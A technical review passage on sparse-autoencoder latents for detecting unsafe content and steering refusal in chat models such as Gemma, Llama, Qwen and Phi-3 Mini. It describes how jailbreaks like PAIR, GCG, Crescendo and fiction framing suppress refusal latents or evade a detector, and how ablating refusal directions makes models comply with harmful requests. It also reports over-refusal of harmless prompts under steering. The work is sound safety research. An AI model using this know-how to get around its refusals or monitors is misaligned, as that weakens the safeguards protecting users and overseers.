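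For five of the chemistry latents, the researchers also looked up the most similar latents in the original dictionary. The nearest matches for a latent about chemical and thermal stability concerned durability, legal protections and safety responsibilities. A similar comparison would quickly check whether jailbreak latents are new.

Koriagin and colleagues also tried a simpler method, adding 1,024 new latents to the Qwen dictionary and training only those, and it did almost as well. Explained variance was the same on the UN debates and slightly higher on chemistry and Russian, but the method used more latents per token and did a little worse on general text. Both methods left the old latents in place, which matters more for judging novelty than these small differences in reconstruction.

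The main obstacle to using the method on safety data is the amount of text it needs. Koriagin and colleagues trained each extra dictionary on a billion tokens. With fewer than 100 million, the extra latents were poorly formed and lowered explained variance on general text by up to 31%. This interference disappeared after about 200 million tokens. A set of 1,500 prompts is far too small by this standard, but the 51-source safety mix would be large enough.

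No one appears to have published an extra dictionary for harmful prompts. Anyone who trains one should also test it on harmless requests. The general text in these experiments comes from educational web pages, which would not show whether a latent for weapons fires on a history student's question.

### Safe examples only

A dictionary's reconstruction error can also indicate that an input is unusual. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that the error of an existing Llama 3.1 8B dictionary grows as inputs move further from familiar text, for example through typing errors, as does the number of irrelevant latents that fire. This suggests that a detector for harmful content could be trained only on safe content and flag anything that differs from it. Such a detector can easily raise false alarms, because harmless inputs such as misspelled questions can also be unusual.

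*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* tests this approach on six chat models. For each model, the researchers trained a dictionary on about 206,000 activations taken at the last token of the model's own reply, so the detector evaluates finished replies rather than requests.

The training data covers mathematics, code, general knowledge, ordinary instructions, the harmless parts of two safety datasets, and the model's refusals of attacks from HarmBench. So the dictionary was trained on some conversations that began with a harmful request, but only on those that ended safely.

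The simpler of the study's two detectors works as follows:

1. Sort the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters with similar latent activations, and compute each cluster's average.
2. Keep the latents that fire most often on safe data (25 to 400 of them, depending on the model) and ignore the rest.
3. Assign a new answer to the cluster c with the nearest average.
4. Add up the differences between the answer's latent activations and that cluster's average, and flag the answer if the total exceeds a threshold.

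With M for the set of latents kept and μ_c for the cluster's average, the total is

s(x) = Σ over i in M of |z_i(x) − μ_c,i|

Clusters are needed because safe answers vary widely. Correct code, for example, lies far from the average of all safe text but close to other code. The second detector learns a separate selection of latents for each cluster, adjusts the dictionary slightly for most of the models, and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

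The test data came from BeaverTails, ToxiGen (a collection of hateful language) and eight kinds of HarmBench attack. The table gives the average AUC.

| Model | Simple detector | Learned detector | Mixture model, raw activations | Linear classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.906 | 0.972 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.942 | 0.993 |
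| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.925 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.861 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.780 | 0.982 |

The mixture model is a standard statistical method that represents safe activations as a combination of Gaussian distributions, without a dictionary. On the five larger models it averaged 0.903, compared with 0.904 and 0.909 for the detectors that use latents. Latents greatly improved another existing detector, so that improvement reflects the detector's poor performance on raw activations. A developer without harmful examples could skip the dictionary with little loss in detection performance.

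Labels still help. On Llama 3 8B, with the threshold set to flag 5% of safe answers, the simple detector caught 46% of unsafe answers and the classifier trained with labels caught 91%.

That classifier used the latents of these same safe-only dictionaries, so its results also show that a dictionary can retain information about harm without training on harmful answers. At the 5% setting it beat a linear probe on raw activations for every model, by 91% to 75% on Llama 3 8B and 94% to 75% on Gemma 4. A small neural network on raw activations matched or came close to it on most models, so the advantage probably comes from the encoder's ReLU step, which lets a linear classifier draw more complicated boundaries. The test did not cover unfamiliar jailbreaks, where latents did worse than a probe on Gemma 2.

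A dictionary may preserve the difference between safe and unsafe answers without having latents dedicated to harm. Within a cluster, nearly the same selected latents fired on safe and unsafe answers, with a typical overlap of at least 94%, but at different strengths. The simple detector could hardly have used a dedicated harm latent anyway, because it ignores latents that seldom fire on safe data. It can flag an answer as unusual but cannot give a readable reason, such as "instructions for fraud".

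### Where harmful examples come back in

The detectors learn from safe data alone, but the researchers chose the numbers of clusters and selected latents by AUC, which requires unsafe examples. On Ministral 8B, for example, the simple detector scored 0.914 with 50 clusters and about 0.77 with 25 or 100. A developer with no unsafe examples would not know how many clusters to use.

Kinds of harmless text absent from training caused a worse problem. The researchers added two such collections, one of everyday sentence completions and one of ordinary requests for help. At the threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe answers, the simple detector flagged between 12% and 92% of this new text, depending on the model. Including the new text among the safe examples lowered the detector's AUC to between 0.27 and 0.75, which was worse than guessing on three of the six models.

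The remedy in *Local Sparsity* is to give each cluster its own scale and offset, fitted on a small labelled sample:

g(x) = a_c s(x) + b_c

This works because unsafe answers and new harmless text fall into different clusters. On every model, two to nine clusters contained half of the unsafe answers, one to three contained half of the new harmless text, and no cluster was in both groups. Labeling 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless text raised the simple detector's AUC to between 0.96 and 0.99 and reduced false alarms on the new text to at most 4.1%.

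One percent of the unsafe data is about 3,100 examples, only about a quarter fewer than the 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts DeepMind used to train its classifiers on Gemma 2. With only about ten labelled examples of each kind, the AUC was between 0.73 and 0.89. The harmless examples in the labelled sample also came from the same collections as those in the test, so a third kind of harmless text could cause false positives again.

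The detector failed when the researchers tested it against an attack that adjusts the wording of a request until the model stops refusing. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, and the detector flagged none of them, even though the attack was not designed to avoid detection. The researchers claim only that the detector can find new kinds of unsafe content from people who are not adapting to the defence.

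For this kind of detection, harmful examples were more important for choosing settings and thresholds than for training the dictionary. The study did not train a dictionary on safe and unsafe answers together, so it is unknown whether harmful examples would also have improved the dictionary. That comparison would be quick, since each of these dictionaries takes less than five minutes to train on a single graphics card.

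## What dictionaries trained on general text already capture about refusal

A developer who wants to study refusal may not need to train a new dictionary. Several groups have searched dictionaries trained on ordinary pretraining text, often for a base model, and found latents for harmful topics and for refusal. Intervening on some of these latents changes whether the chat model refuses. Few of the studies included a second dictionary trained on harmful requests or jailbreak prompts for comparison, so most can't rule out a benefit from such data.

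### Base-model dictionaries on chat text

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained dictionaries for six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Each dictionary has 65,536 latents, uses 100 of them per token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of general text from SlimPajama. When they tested the dictionaries on LMSYS conversations instead of SlimPajama, the unexplained share of the variance rose by about 5%, which appears to mean percentage points. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. The change of text therefore increased the unexplained variance more than the change of model did, which agrees with the control that Kissane and colleagues ran on Qwen 1.5.

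For comparison, the researchers trained dictionaries on the chat models with LMSYS text. These reconstructed chat activations about 9% better, despite having a quarter as much training text. The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with very little loss at any step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the Qwen base models' training data.

### Measuring drift

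The researchers propose that chat training mostly changes when existing features activate and adds few new ones. They call this feature drift. To measure it, they ran the same SlimPajama tokens through the base and chat versions of each model. They kept only the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13 to 17% of the total, and computed two ratios:

explained ratio = ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

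intersection ratio = (latents active in both models) / (latents active in either)

An explained ratio below 1 means that the dictionary's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The measured ratios were 0.3 to 0.7, but a ratio below 1 is easy to get on these tokens. If two activations have equal length and a cosine similarity below 0.9, the squared distance between them is more than 20% of their squared length, so any reconstruction with a squared error below 20% gets a ratio below 1.

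The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, 18 to 67 were shared. Chat training had clearly changed which latents fire, but this doesn't rule out new features. An SAE can approximate a new direction by combining several old latents, which would also lower the ratio.

### Latents that drift towards harmful instructions

For Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues computed r at layer 15 from four collections of harmful instructions and from Alpaca. They passed the chat model's activations through the SlimPajama dictionary and ranked the latents by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They then repeated the ranking with the base model's activations. The top 64 latents in the two rankings had only 5 in common.

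For each ranking, they found which combination of the top k latents came closest to r. The table gives that combination's cosine similarity to r.

| Latents used (k) | Ranked on the base model | Ranked on the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Even the best combination misses about 74% of r's squared length. The method probably made the fit worse than it had to be, because it allowed only positive weights and only latents that are more active on harmful instructions. In the Qwen 1.5 experiment, one of the three most important latents in each dictionary fired after harmless instructions, so this method would have excluded it.

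To test whether the drifted latents affect refusal, the researchers removed the rebuilt direction from the chat model's activations and had a classifier judge the model's replies to 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction rebuilt from 64 chat-ranked latents cut the share of safe replies from 100% to about 10%, as did removing r itself. Removing the direction rebuilt from 64 base-ranked latents cut it only to about 70%. Adding the chat-ranked direction made the model refuse about half of 100 harmless instructions, while adding the base-ranked direction made it refuse fewer than 5%.

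A dictionary trained on a base model and web text contained latents that could be combined to control refusal in the chat model. It is less certain that drift explains this. The base model has no chat template, so the researchers read its activations at a line break after the instruction and the chat model's at the last template token. Some of the difference between the rankings may come from the format. They also fitted the weights to r, so the test doesn't show that anyone would have found an effective combination of the old latents without r.

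The rebuilt direction worked as well as r, which is surprising because its cosine similarity to r is only 0.51. The component of r perpendicular to the rebuilt direction has about 86% of r's length, and removing the rebuilt direction leaves that component in place. Much of r may therefore have little to do with causing refusal.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* breaks down a refusal direction for Qwen3 1.7B using one of the Qwen team's general-text dictionaries. The main components are seven latents for tone and wording, including hedging, official language, polite phrasing, the first person and apologies. Only the latent that promotes a refusal's opening word had the causal effect on refusal. The apology latent fired on 97% of refusals, but strengthening it never made the model open with an apology.

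### Harm latents and refusal latents

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for latents with a causal role in refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used published dictionaries trained on general text for the base models, from Lieberum and colleagues for Gemma and He and colleagues for Llama.

The researchers took the ten latents in each layer whose directions were most similar to r, estimated how much each one affected the first word of the reply, and kept the 20 with the largest effect across all layers. Weakening these 20 made both models answer harmful requests they normally refuse.

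The researchers repeated the search for seven categories of harm. They treat the latents that appeared in every category, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, as refusal latents, and those that appeared in only some categories as harm latents. Weakening the harm latents lowered the activation of the refusal latents by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for weakening random latents. This suggests that the models first detect a harmful subject, which then triggers a more general refusal.

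The refusal latents were most active on the template tokens at the end of the prompt. In Qwen 1.5, the Pile dictionary had no clean latent at that position for harmful requests, so this dictionary may have been an unlucky case or too small. The published descriptions of the refusal latents are vague and mention themes such as compliance and approval. Yeo and colleagues say that some of their latents are hard to interpret or not obviously relevant, and suggest training dictionaries on chat-model activations to improve this.

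Latents for harmful subjects are easier to interpret. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) used another of DeepMind's general-text dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, at layer 5, well before the layer where they measured r. They calculated how a small change in each early activation would affect the model's later activation along r, then looked for latents whose directions matched the changes with the largest effect.

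They tried this on three harmless prompts near the border of what the model refuses. For a question about testing a new bacterium in a lab, the top latents included one for infectious disease. Adding it made the model refuse and mention a potentially dangerous pathogen. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, adding a latent for scams made the model refuse to explain how to scam people. Latents for greetings and social gestures had the opposite effect on a prompt about hugging.

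In a comment on the post, one of the researchers calls the three prompts "very cherry-picked" and says the method is sensitive to wording. The prompts still show that a general-text dictionary can have distinct latents for fraud, disease and sexual content, and that these latents can influence refusal. This is unsurprising, since web text discusses all three subjects at length, but it weakens the case for adding harmful requests just to get latents for categories of harm.

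### What jailbreak framing does to the latents

Yeo and colleagues also studied successful jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. They had GPT-4o rewrite each disguised request in plain terms and, if the model refused the plain version, compared latent activations on the two. The table shows how much lower the activations were on the disguised version.

| Model | Latents | Jailbreak succeeded | Jailbreak failed |
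|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal | 73% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 49% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, the harm latents barely changed even when the jailbreak worked, so the model apparently still represented the harmful subject but did not refuse. Appending text that presents a request as fiction or satire also reduced the refusal latents' activation by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. These effects were visible without a dictionary trained on jailbreaks because the relevant change was in latents for refusal, not for the disguise.

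The researchers then tested whether the refusal latents help to classify adversarial prompts. Using plain harmful and harmless prompts, they trained one classifier on the refusal latents and a linear probe on raw activations. They tested the two classifiers on new plain harmful prompts and on jailbreaks that had worked on the model. The classifier trained on refusal latents was much more accurate on the jailbreaks, at 0.85 against the probe's 0.52 for Gemma and 0.66 against 0.03 for Llama.

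For these scores, Yeo and colleagues counted a classifier as correct when it labelled a successful jailbreak *harmless*, because the model had not refused it. This makes the scores easy to misread, and the results look different when restated as the share of prompts that each classifier labelled harmful.

| Model | Classifier | Plain harmful requests | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Raw activations | 85% | 48% |
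| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal latents | 88% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Raw activations | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal latents | 83% | 34% |

The refusal latents are better at predicting whether the model will refuse, but as detectors of harmful requests they would miss most of the jailbreaks that matter. The probe on raw activations flagged more of them, but these two groups contain no harmless prompts, so the percentages don't measure false alarms. For Llama, a classifier on random latents flagged 99% of both groups, which is useless in practice. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict DeepMind's finding that linear probes detect harmful intent better than latents do.

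### A shared core and a long tail

Joad and colleagues compared 11 refusal directions. The four for hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.92 with one another. The lowest similarities among the 11 involved other kinds of refusal, such as replies to incomplete questions. A dictionary that represents refusal of one kind of harm well may therefore also capture much of the refusal of other harms.

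Joad and colleagues used DeepMind's general-text dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B IT to see which latents the 11 sets have in common. They looked at one token just before the reply and, for each set, listed the 1,000 latents whose firing rate was most elevated on refused harmful prompts compared with answered benign ones.

| Layer | Latents in at least one list | Latents in all 11 lists |
|---|---|---|
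| 9 | 8.55% | 3.61% (591) |
| 20 | 8.76% | 3.16% (517) |
| 31 | 9.64% | 2.57% (421) |

The latents in all 11 lists form the core, which includes latents for requests for harmful content, illegal material and disinformation. The rest form the tail, which includes latents for particular harms, such as ridicule and coercive messages, and for tasks the model can't do, such as transcribing audio. At later layers, the core is smaller and the tail is longer.

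The core may be less specific to refusal than it seems. All the lists come from the same token position, where only a limited number of latents are likely to fire, and a list of 1,000 can include many that have little to do with refusing. Lists for an unrelated contrast, such as long and short questions, would show how much overlap the position alone produces. Several core latents also got different descriptions in different prompt sets, relating to harm in one and to the model's abilities in another.

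If the frequency argument holds, general text should be more likely to miss the tail than the core, because each specialised concept is rarer. The study can't confirm this because it could only list latents that the general-text dictionary already had. That dictionary evidently has latents for harassment, crime and audio. Any concept it lacks would have to be rare in web text, such as the wording of a jailbreak template or the combination of a specific harm with a request to an assistant. Repeating the analysis with a chat-trained dictionary of the same size would show whether its tail is longer.

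Joad and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where averaging the directions of the top refusal latents gave a vector that induced refusal. Those latents came from a dictionary in Arditi's release whose training mix was about 30% chat logs, so the result is not evidence about dictionaries trained only on general text. The same method worked with the Gemma dictionaries, though on both models it also made the model refuse harmless prompts.

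### Prompts for searching and prompts for training

Researchers can use harmful prompts to find latents in a dictionary that was not trained on them. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen team used WildJailbreak prompts to examine one of its general-text dictionaries, which has about 65,000 latents and covers layer 30 of Qwen3 8B.

To find safety concepts that existing fine-tuning data neglects, the team had a language model rate each latent's description for relevance to safety training. They then ran a sample of WildJailbreak through the dictionary and noted which relevant latents never fired. GPT-4 wrote direct and disguised prompts for those latents, and the team kept only those that activated the intended latent. These prompts activated 99.74% of the target latents. The same number of safety prompts generated without targets left substantial gaps in coverage, as did prompts sampled from WildJailbreak.

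The general-text dictionary had latents that were rated relevant to safety but that many jailbreak prompts did not activate. A dictionary trained only on WildJailbreak would have been unlikely to learn them. Some may be only loosely related to safety, because the ratings were based on descriptions of the latents.

The team then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 4,000 WildJailbreak examples and 4,000 of the new ones. Safety accuracy, which averages performance on harmful and harmless prompts, was 77.75%, compared with 71.75% when the model was fine-tuned on 8,000 WildJailbreak examples. All of the gain came from harmless prompts, where wrongful refusals fell from 34.5% to 20.5%. The share of successful attacks rose slightly, from 22% to 24%.

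Finding useful latents also takes few labelled examples. In another experiment, the team ranked latents by how much more often they fired on toxic text than on clean text, and flagged any passage on which one of the top few fired. On English text, the best layer reached an F1 score above 0.90. Searching with a tenth of the labelled examples kept about 99% of the classifier's performance, averaged over 13 languages. Latents found with English examples also worked well in Russian and French but less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. The team did not compare this rule with a linear probe. Toxic language is also much more common on the web than harmful requests to a chatbot.

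When researchers add harmful prompts to a dictionary's training data and then use the same prompts to find its best latents, a good result could come entirely from the search, so the fair comparison is to search the original dictionary with the same prompts. DeepMind made this comparison on Gemma 2 and found that adding the prompts brought no significant gain over chat data alone.

### Safety latents that stay silent

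A search based on which latents fire can miss relevant ones. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, point out that a latent can be inactive either because the input doesn't push it towards firing or because the input does but other active latents keep it below its threshold. They call the second kind suppressed, and argue that some jailbreaks work by suppressing latents that refusal depends on.

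The study uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feedforward layer's output from its input. Researchers can use them to estimate how strongly one latent promotes or suppresses another. The study covers five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The transcoders for Gemma 2 2B come from Gemma Scope, which DeepMind trained on general text. Those for the other four models come from separate releases whose training text may differ, so they are weaker evidence about what dictionaries trained on general text capture.

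Swain and Dutta, like *Qwen-Scope*, used WildJailbreak prompts to search for latents. From about 86,000 prompts per model, they selected 50 latents that were consistently more active on refused prompts than on benign ones. For 78 to 100% of these candidates, depending on the model, switching off that latent alone turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer. One changed refusal is weak evidence, because the language models that judged the answers disagreed on 3.5 to 6.4% of the labels for successful jailbreaks. But the strongest latents had a much larger effect, and switching off the top one changed 82.5% of the refusals tested.

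The researchers then compared refused requests with rewritten versions that got past the refusal, tracking ten latents in each of three chat models. Activation fell for 20 of the 30 latents, and suppression from other latents increased for 19 of those 20. In Qwen3 8B, two of the most important latents lost more than half their activation while the suppression on them more than tripled. The other 10 of the 30 latents became more active, so suppression is at most part of the explanation.

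Strengthening the latents that suppress refusal, without changing the prompt, turned up to 29% of refusals into compliance, compared with 5% for random latents. In Gemma 2 2B, restoring a single latent to its original activation brought back the refusal in only 27 of 182 cases, so refusal apparently depends on several latents together.

Swain and Dutta rank latents by a score that multiplies how strongly the input drives a latent, how strongly other latents suppress it, and how often refusals disappear without it. They measure drive and suppression relative to the average, so two below-average values also give a positive product. In Gemma 3 4B, the three latents that lost the most activation under attack were below average on both. A high score therefore doesn't always mean that a latent is strongly driven and strongly suppressed.

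Probes on the score's components separated benign from refused prompts with an AUC of 0.788 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.546 for r and 0.668 for the activations of all active latents. Both baselines are far weaker than the trained probe on residual-stream activations that DeepMind used, so the result doesn't show that suppressed latents make better detectors.

For Gemma 2 2B, Swain and Dutta had a language model describe ten of the latents based on the answers that changed. Some are fairly specialised, such as one for disclosing confidential information and one for spreading harmful content that already exists. These tended to have the largest effects on refusal, perhaps because no other latent has the same function. This is further evidence that training on general text can produce part of the long tail, even with only 16,384 latents per layer.

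If a researcher runs jailbreak prompts through a general-text dictionary and finds no active latent for harm, the dictionary may still have one that the prompts suppress. The rewritten requests in this study were framed as fiction, technical documentation or teaching material, all of which are common in general text. A general-text dictionary may therefore represent much jailbreak framing as ordinary fiction or documentation, without a latent specific to jailbreaks.

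### A direction spread over many latents

The main opposing evidence is that general-text dictionaries often need many latents to represent r. Earlier examples are the Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that Krzyzanowski examined and the Pile dictionary for Qwen 1.5. Galichin and colleagues' SlimPajama dictionary for Gemma 2 2B is another.

Other dictionaries captured refusal better. Joad and colleagues summed the contributions of the top refusal latents on each prompt in Gemma 2 9B IT, and the average cosine similarity between the sum and the corresponding refusal direction was between 0.85 and 0.97. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports that two latents reconstructed a refusal direction for Phi-3 Mini well enough to steer with. Two search algorithms and a simple comparison of averages all picked the same pair. The researchers had added no data resembling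 the harmful requests in AdvBench, but the dictionary's training text may still have included chats.

The models, dictionaries and methods differ too much to show why r is compact in some cases and spread out in others. Part of the reason may be that r mixes refusal with politeness, formality and the subject of the request. An accurate reconstruction would then need latents for all of these, even if only a few affect the decision to refuse. Yeo and colleagues needed only 20 latents across all layers to influence refusal in Gemma 2 2B, even though r is so spread out in that model.

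The number of latents needed to rebuild r matters little to someone who only wants to steer refusal, because they can use r directly. It matters more to a researcher who wants to use the latents to understand why a model refused. A list of 64 latents that together miss most of r explains the refusal poorly, so the single latent that the Qwen 1.5 dictionary learned from chat logs has its clearest advantage here.

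## Phi-3 Mini: steering refusal with a latent and what it costs

A developer can also try to use a refusal latent to control the model. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthened one latent in Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. The model then refused far more harmful requests, including jailbreaks. But it also refused more harmless ones and did worse on ordinary questions about history, medicine and arithmetic. The autoencoder's training data included tens of thousands of jailbreak prompts, so adding such data was not enough to produce a latent that changes only refusal.

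### The dictionary and its training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary with 24,576 latents, 32 active per token, on the residual stream after Phi-3 Mini's sixth layer. They trained dictionaries at six depths and chose this one because its training loss was far lower. They did not investigate why, and a low loss doesn't show that a layer is a good place to control refusal.

| Source | Content | Share of examples |
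|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Web pages | 86.0% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Chat logs | 5.6% |
| WildChat | Chat logs | 4.8% |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreak prompts | 1.7% |
| ToxiGen | Hateful language | 1.5% |
| WildGuard, training set | Harmful and harmless prompts | 0.5% |

The mixture had about 2.6 million examples and 2 billion tokens, all in Phi-3 Mini's chat format. About 43,000 examples came from WildJailbreak and 13,000 from WildGuard, far more than DeepMind added for Gemma 2. The researchers gave conversations a larger share because their safety tests are conversations. They did not train a second dictionary on a different mixture, so the experiment can't show whether the added prompts improved the latents. One of their main tests is the WildGuard test set, which closely resembles part of the dictionary's training data.

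### Finding a latent from one refusal

To find candidate latents, the researchers asked Phi-3 Mini to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. The model refused, and 52 latents were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers then strengthened each of the 52 in turn while the model responded to 250 prompts from the WildGuard test set.

Without steering, the model refused 57.5% of the harmful prompts in this sample and 5.8% of the harmless ones. Only 13 of the latents raised refusal of harmful prompts, four of them by about half a percentage point. Latents 22373 and 20528 stood out. Latent 22373 raised refusal of harmful prompts to 97%, but raised refusal of harmless prompts to 65%. Latent 20528 raised the two rates to 84% and 18%. The researchers chose latent 22373 for their main tests.

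A single refusal was therefore enough to find a latent that works across many kinds of harm, although choosing among the candidates still required labelled prompts. The search considers only latents that are active while the model writes a refusal, so it may favour latents that represent the wording of refusals. It would miss a latent that fires only before the refusal begins, as the clearest one in Qwen 1.5 did.

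### Clamping

Clamping sets one latent to a fixed value c, whatever its activation would have been, and leaves the others unchanged. If x̂′ is the reconstruction after this change, the model continues with

x′ = x̂′ + (x − x̂)

The term in brackets is the dictionary's original reconstruction error, which the researchers add back so that the model doesn't lose the information the dictionary missed. Because only latent i has changed, the formula simplifies to

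x′ = x + (c − z_i) d_i

When the latent is inactive on a token, z_i is zero, and clamping it to c adds the vector c·d_i to the activation. Clamping is therefore almost the same as ordinary steering with a fixed vector, and the dictionary mainly contributes the choice of direction. Every direction in this dictionary has length one, so clamping an inactive latent to 12 moves the activation by a distance of 12.

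### More refusals of both kinds

The researchers compared clamp values of 10 and 12 with a system prompt that told the model to be responsible and to keep refusing if users insisted.

| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused, WildGuard | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmful prompts refused, XSTest | 90.5% | 96.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
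| Harmless prompts refused, WildGuard | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

On WildGuard, a clamp of 10 raised refusal of harmful prompts by 32 percentage points and refusal of harmless prompts by 35. The latent made the model more cautious in general, but no better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. A clamp of 12 had a worse balance, raising refusal of harmful prompts by 38 points and of harmless prompts by 62.

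Steering also helped against Crescendo, an attack in which GPT-4o starts with innocent questions and works towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. The attack's average success rate on five topics fell from 55.9% to 42.7% at clamp 10 and 32.6% at clamp 12. Success at getting malware instructions fell by about half, but success at getting vaccine misinformation fell only from 21.9% to 17.2%.

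However, the Crescendo figures are unreliable. For what appears to be the same system prompt, the paper gives average success rates of 29% in one comparison and 71% in another. That difference is larger than the effect of steering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the language model judging the conversations is part of the problem.

Another attack, PAIR, uses one language model to repeatedly rewrite a harmful request until the target model complies. PAIR succeeded 91.4% of the time without steering, 82.0% at clamp 6, 70.3% at clamp 8, 41.1% at clamp 10 and 10.0% at clamp 12. Most of this reduction came at clamp values that also hurt Phi-3 Mini's other abilities.

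The exception was GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to a request. The researchers clamped latents 22373 and 20528 together, each to only 4. The attack's success rate fell from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU fell by just three points and GSM8K rose slightly. They suggest that these strings work by suppressing refusal, and that clamping directly prevents this suppression. But they had optimised the strings on the model without steering, and an attacker who knew about the clamp could optimise against it.

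### Lower scores on ordinary questions

The steered model's benchmark scores fell because it got more questions wrong. The researchers looked for refusals in its benchmark answers and found none. When asked how many units were empty in a 120-unit apartment building that was three-quarters occupied, the model answered 270 instead of 30.

At clamp 12, accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including subjects unlikely to trigger refusal. World history fell from 81% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. College mathematics fell only from 35% to 30%, but that halved its margin over guessing.

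The steered model also chose option C much more often than the other options, so some of the fall on MMLU may come from a bias towards that letter rather than lost knowledge. That bias can't explain the similar fall on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number.

In a repeat of the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the benchmark losses depended heavily on steering strength. Clamping the better of two latents to 1.5 raised refusal of harmful WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 72.8%, while MMLU fell by 2.4 points and GSM8K rose slightly. At 2.5, refusal of harmful prompts reached 80.0%, but GSM8K dropped from 78.9% to 60.7%. Raising the clamp to 3 added only two more points of refusal and reduced GSM8K to 7.1%. A developer would have to keep the clamp well below the value at which performance collapses, and that value may differ between tasks.

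Steering only when a classifier flags the prompt as harmful avoids most of the side effects. With latent 22373 clamped to 12 under this rule, Phi-3 Mini refused 85.9% of harmful WildGuard prompts and 9.1% of harmless ones, and scored 66.2% on MMLU. But the classifier accounts for much of this result. A system that declined every flagged prompt would refuse at least as many harmful ones without a dictionary. The researchers did not include this comparison.

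### Reconstruction error, mixed latents and entanglement

Reconstruction error is the easiest cause to rule out. The researchers added the error back during steering. They also ran Phi-3 Mini on the dictionary's reconstructions without clamping, and MMLU fell by 2.3 points while TruthfulQA and GSM8K rose slightly. These changes are much smaller than those from clamping.

Latent 22373 might instead mix refusal with other concepts, such as a formal tone or the usual wording of an assistant's reply, in which case clamping it would strengthen those too. In a related test, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the latent's value instead of fixing it, so that steering would act mainly where the latent was already active. MMLU fell to 43.7% at a factor of 250 and to 1.8% at 500, which is far below chance, so the model was no longer giving valid answers. The researchers take this as a sign that the latent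 is active on harmless benchmark questions. But they multiplied the value before the dictionary discarded weak activations, so a factor of 500 could have amplified a weak activation that would normally be set to zero.

A third explanation, given in the paper's abstract, is that the model's refusal mechanism is entangled with its general abilities. If later layers use the same direction both for refusal and for answering other questions, steering with even a perfect refusal latent would damage those abilities.

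The damage from steering doesn't seem specific to refusal. The researchers also strengthened latent 216, which makes the model discuss Western philosophy and was also active in the Molotov refusal. Benchmark scores could fall even further than with the refusal latent, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The researchers conclude from this test that the damage reflects a general limitation of steering with latents.

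A simpler possibility is that clamping moves the activations too far. It shifts them on every token, and a large enough shift in almost any direction could produce activations unlike any that later layers received in training. The sudden collapse of Llama's GSM8K score fits this explanation. Shifting the activations by the same distance in a random direction would test it, but the researchers did not try this.

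### What better training data could change

Adding more harmful prompts to the dictionary's training data doesn't change the model, so it can't separate mechanisms that are entangled in the model itself. If the latent mixes refusal with concepts that usually accompany it, the added prompts could help the dictionary learn to represent them separately. The training data would probably need both varied refusals and harmless replies in a similar tone.

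A cleaner latent could also work with a smaller push. Suppose that the model refuses when its activation moves a distance m along some direction, and that the latent's direction has cosine similarity s with it. The push then needs a length of m/s, and the part of it that goes sideways has length

m √(1 − s²) / s

With s = 0.5, the push is 2m long and its sideways part is 1.7m. With s = 0.9, these fall to 1.1m and 0.5m. Such an improvement is plausible because training on chat logs produced a latent much closer to the refusal direction r in Qwen 1.5. However, O'Brien and colleagues do not report how close latent 22373 is to r, and their training mixture already contained chat logs and jailbreaks. They suggest that a larger dictionary might give more precise latents.

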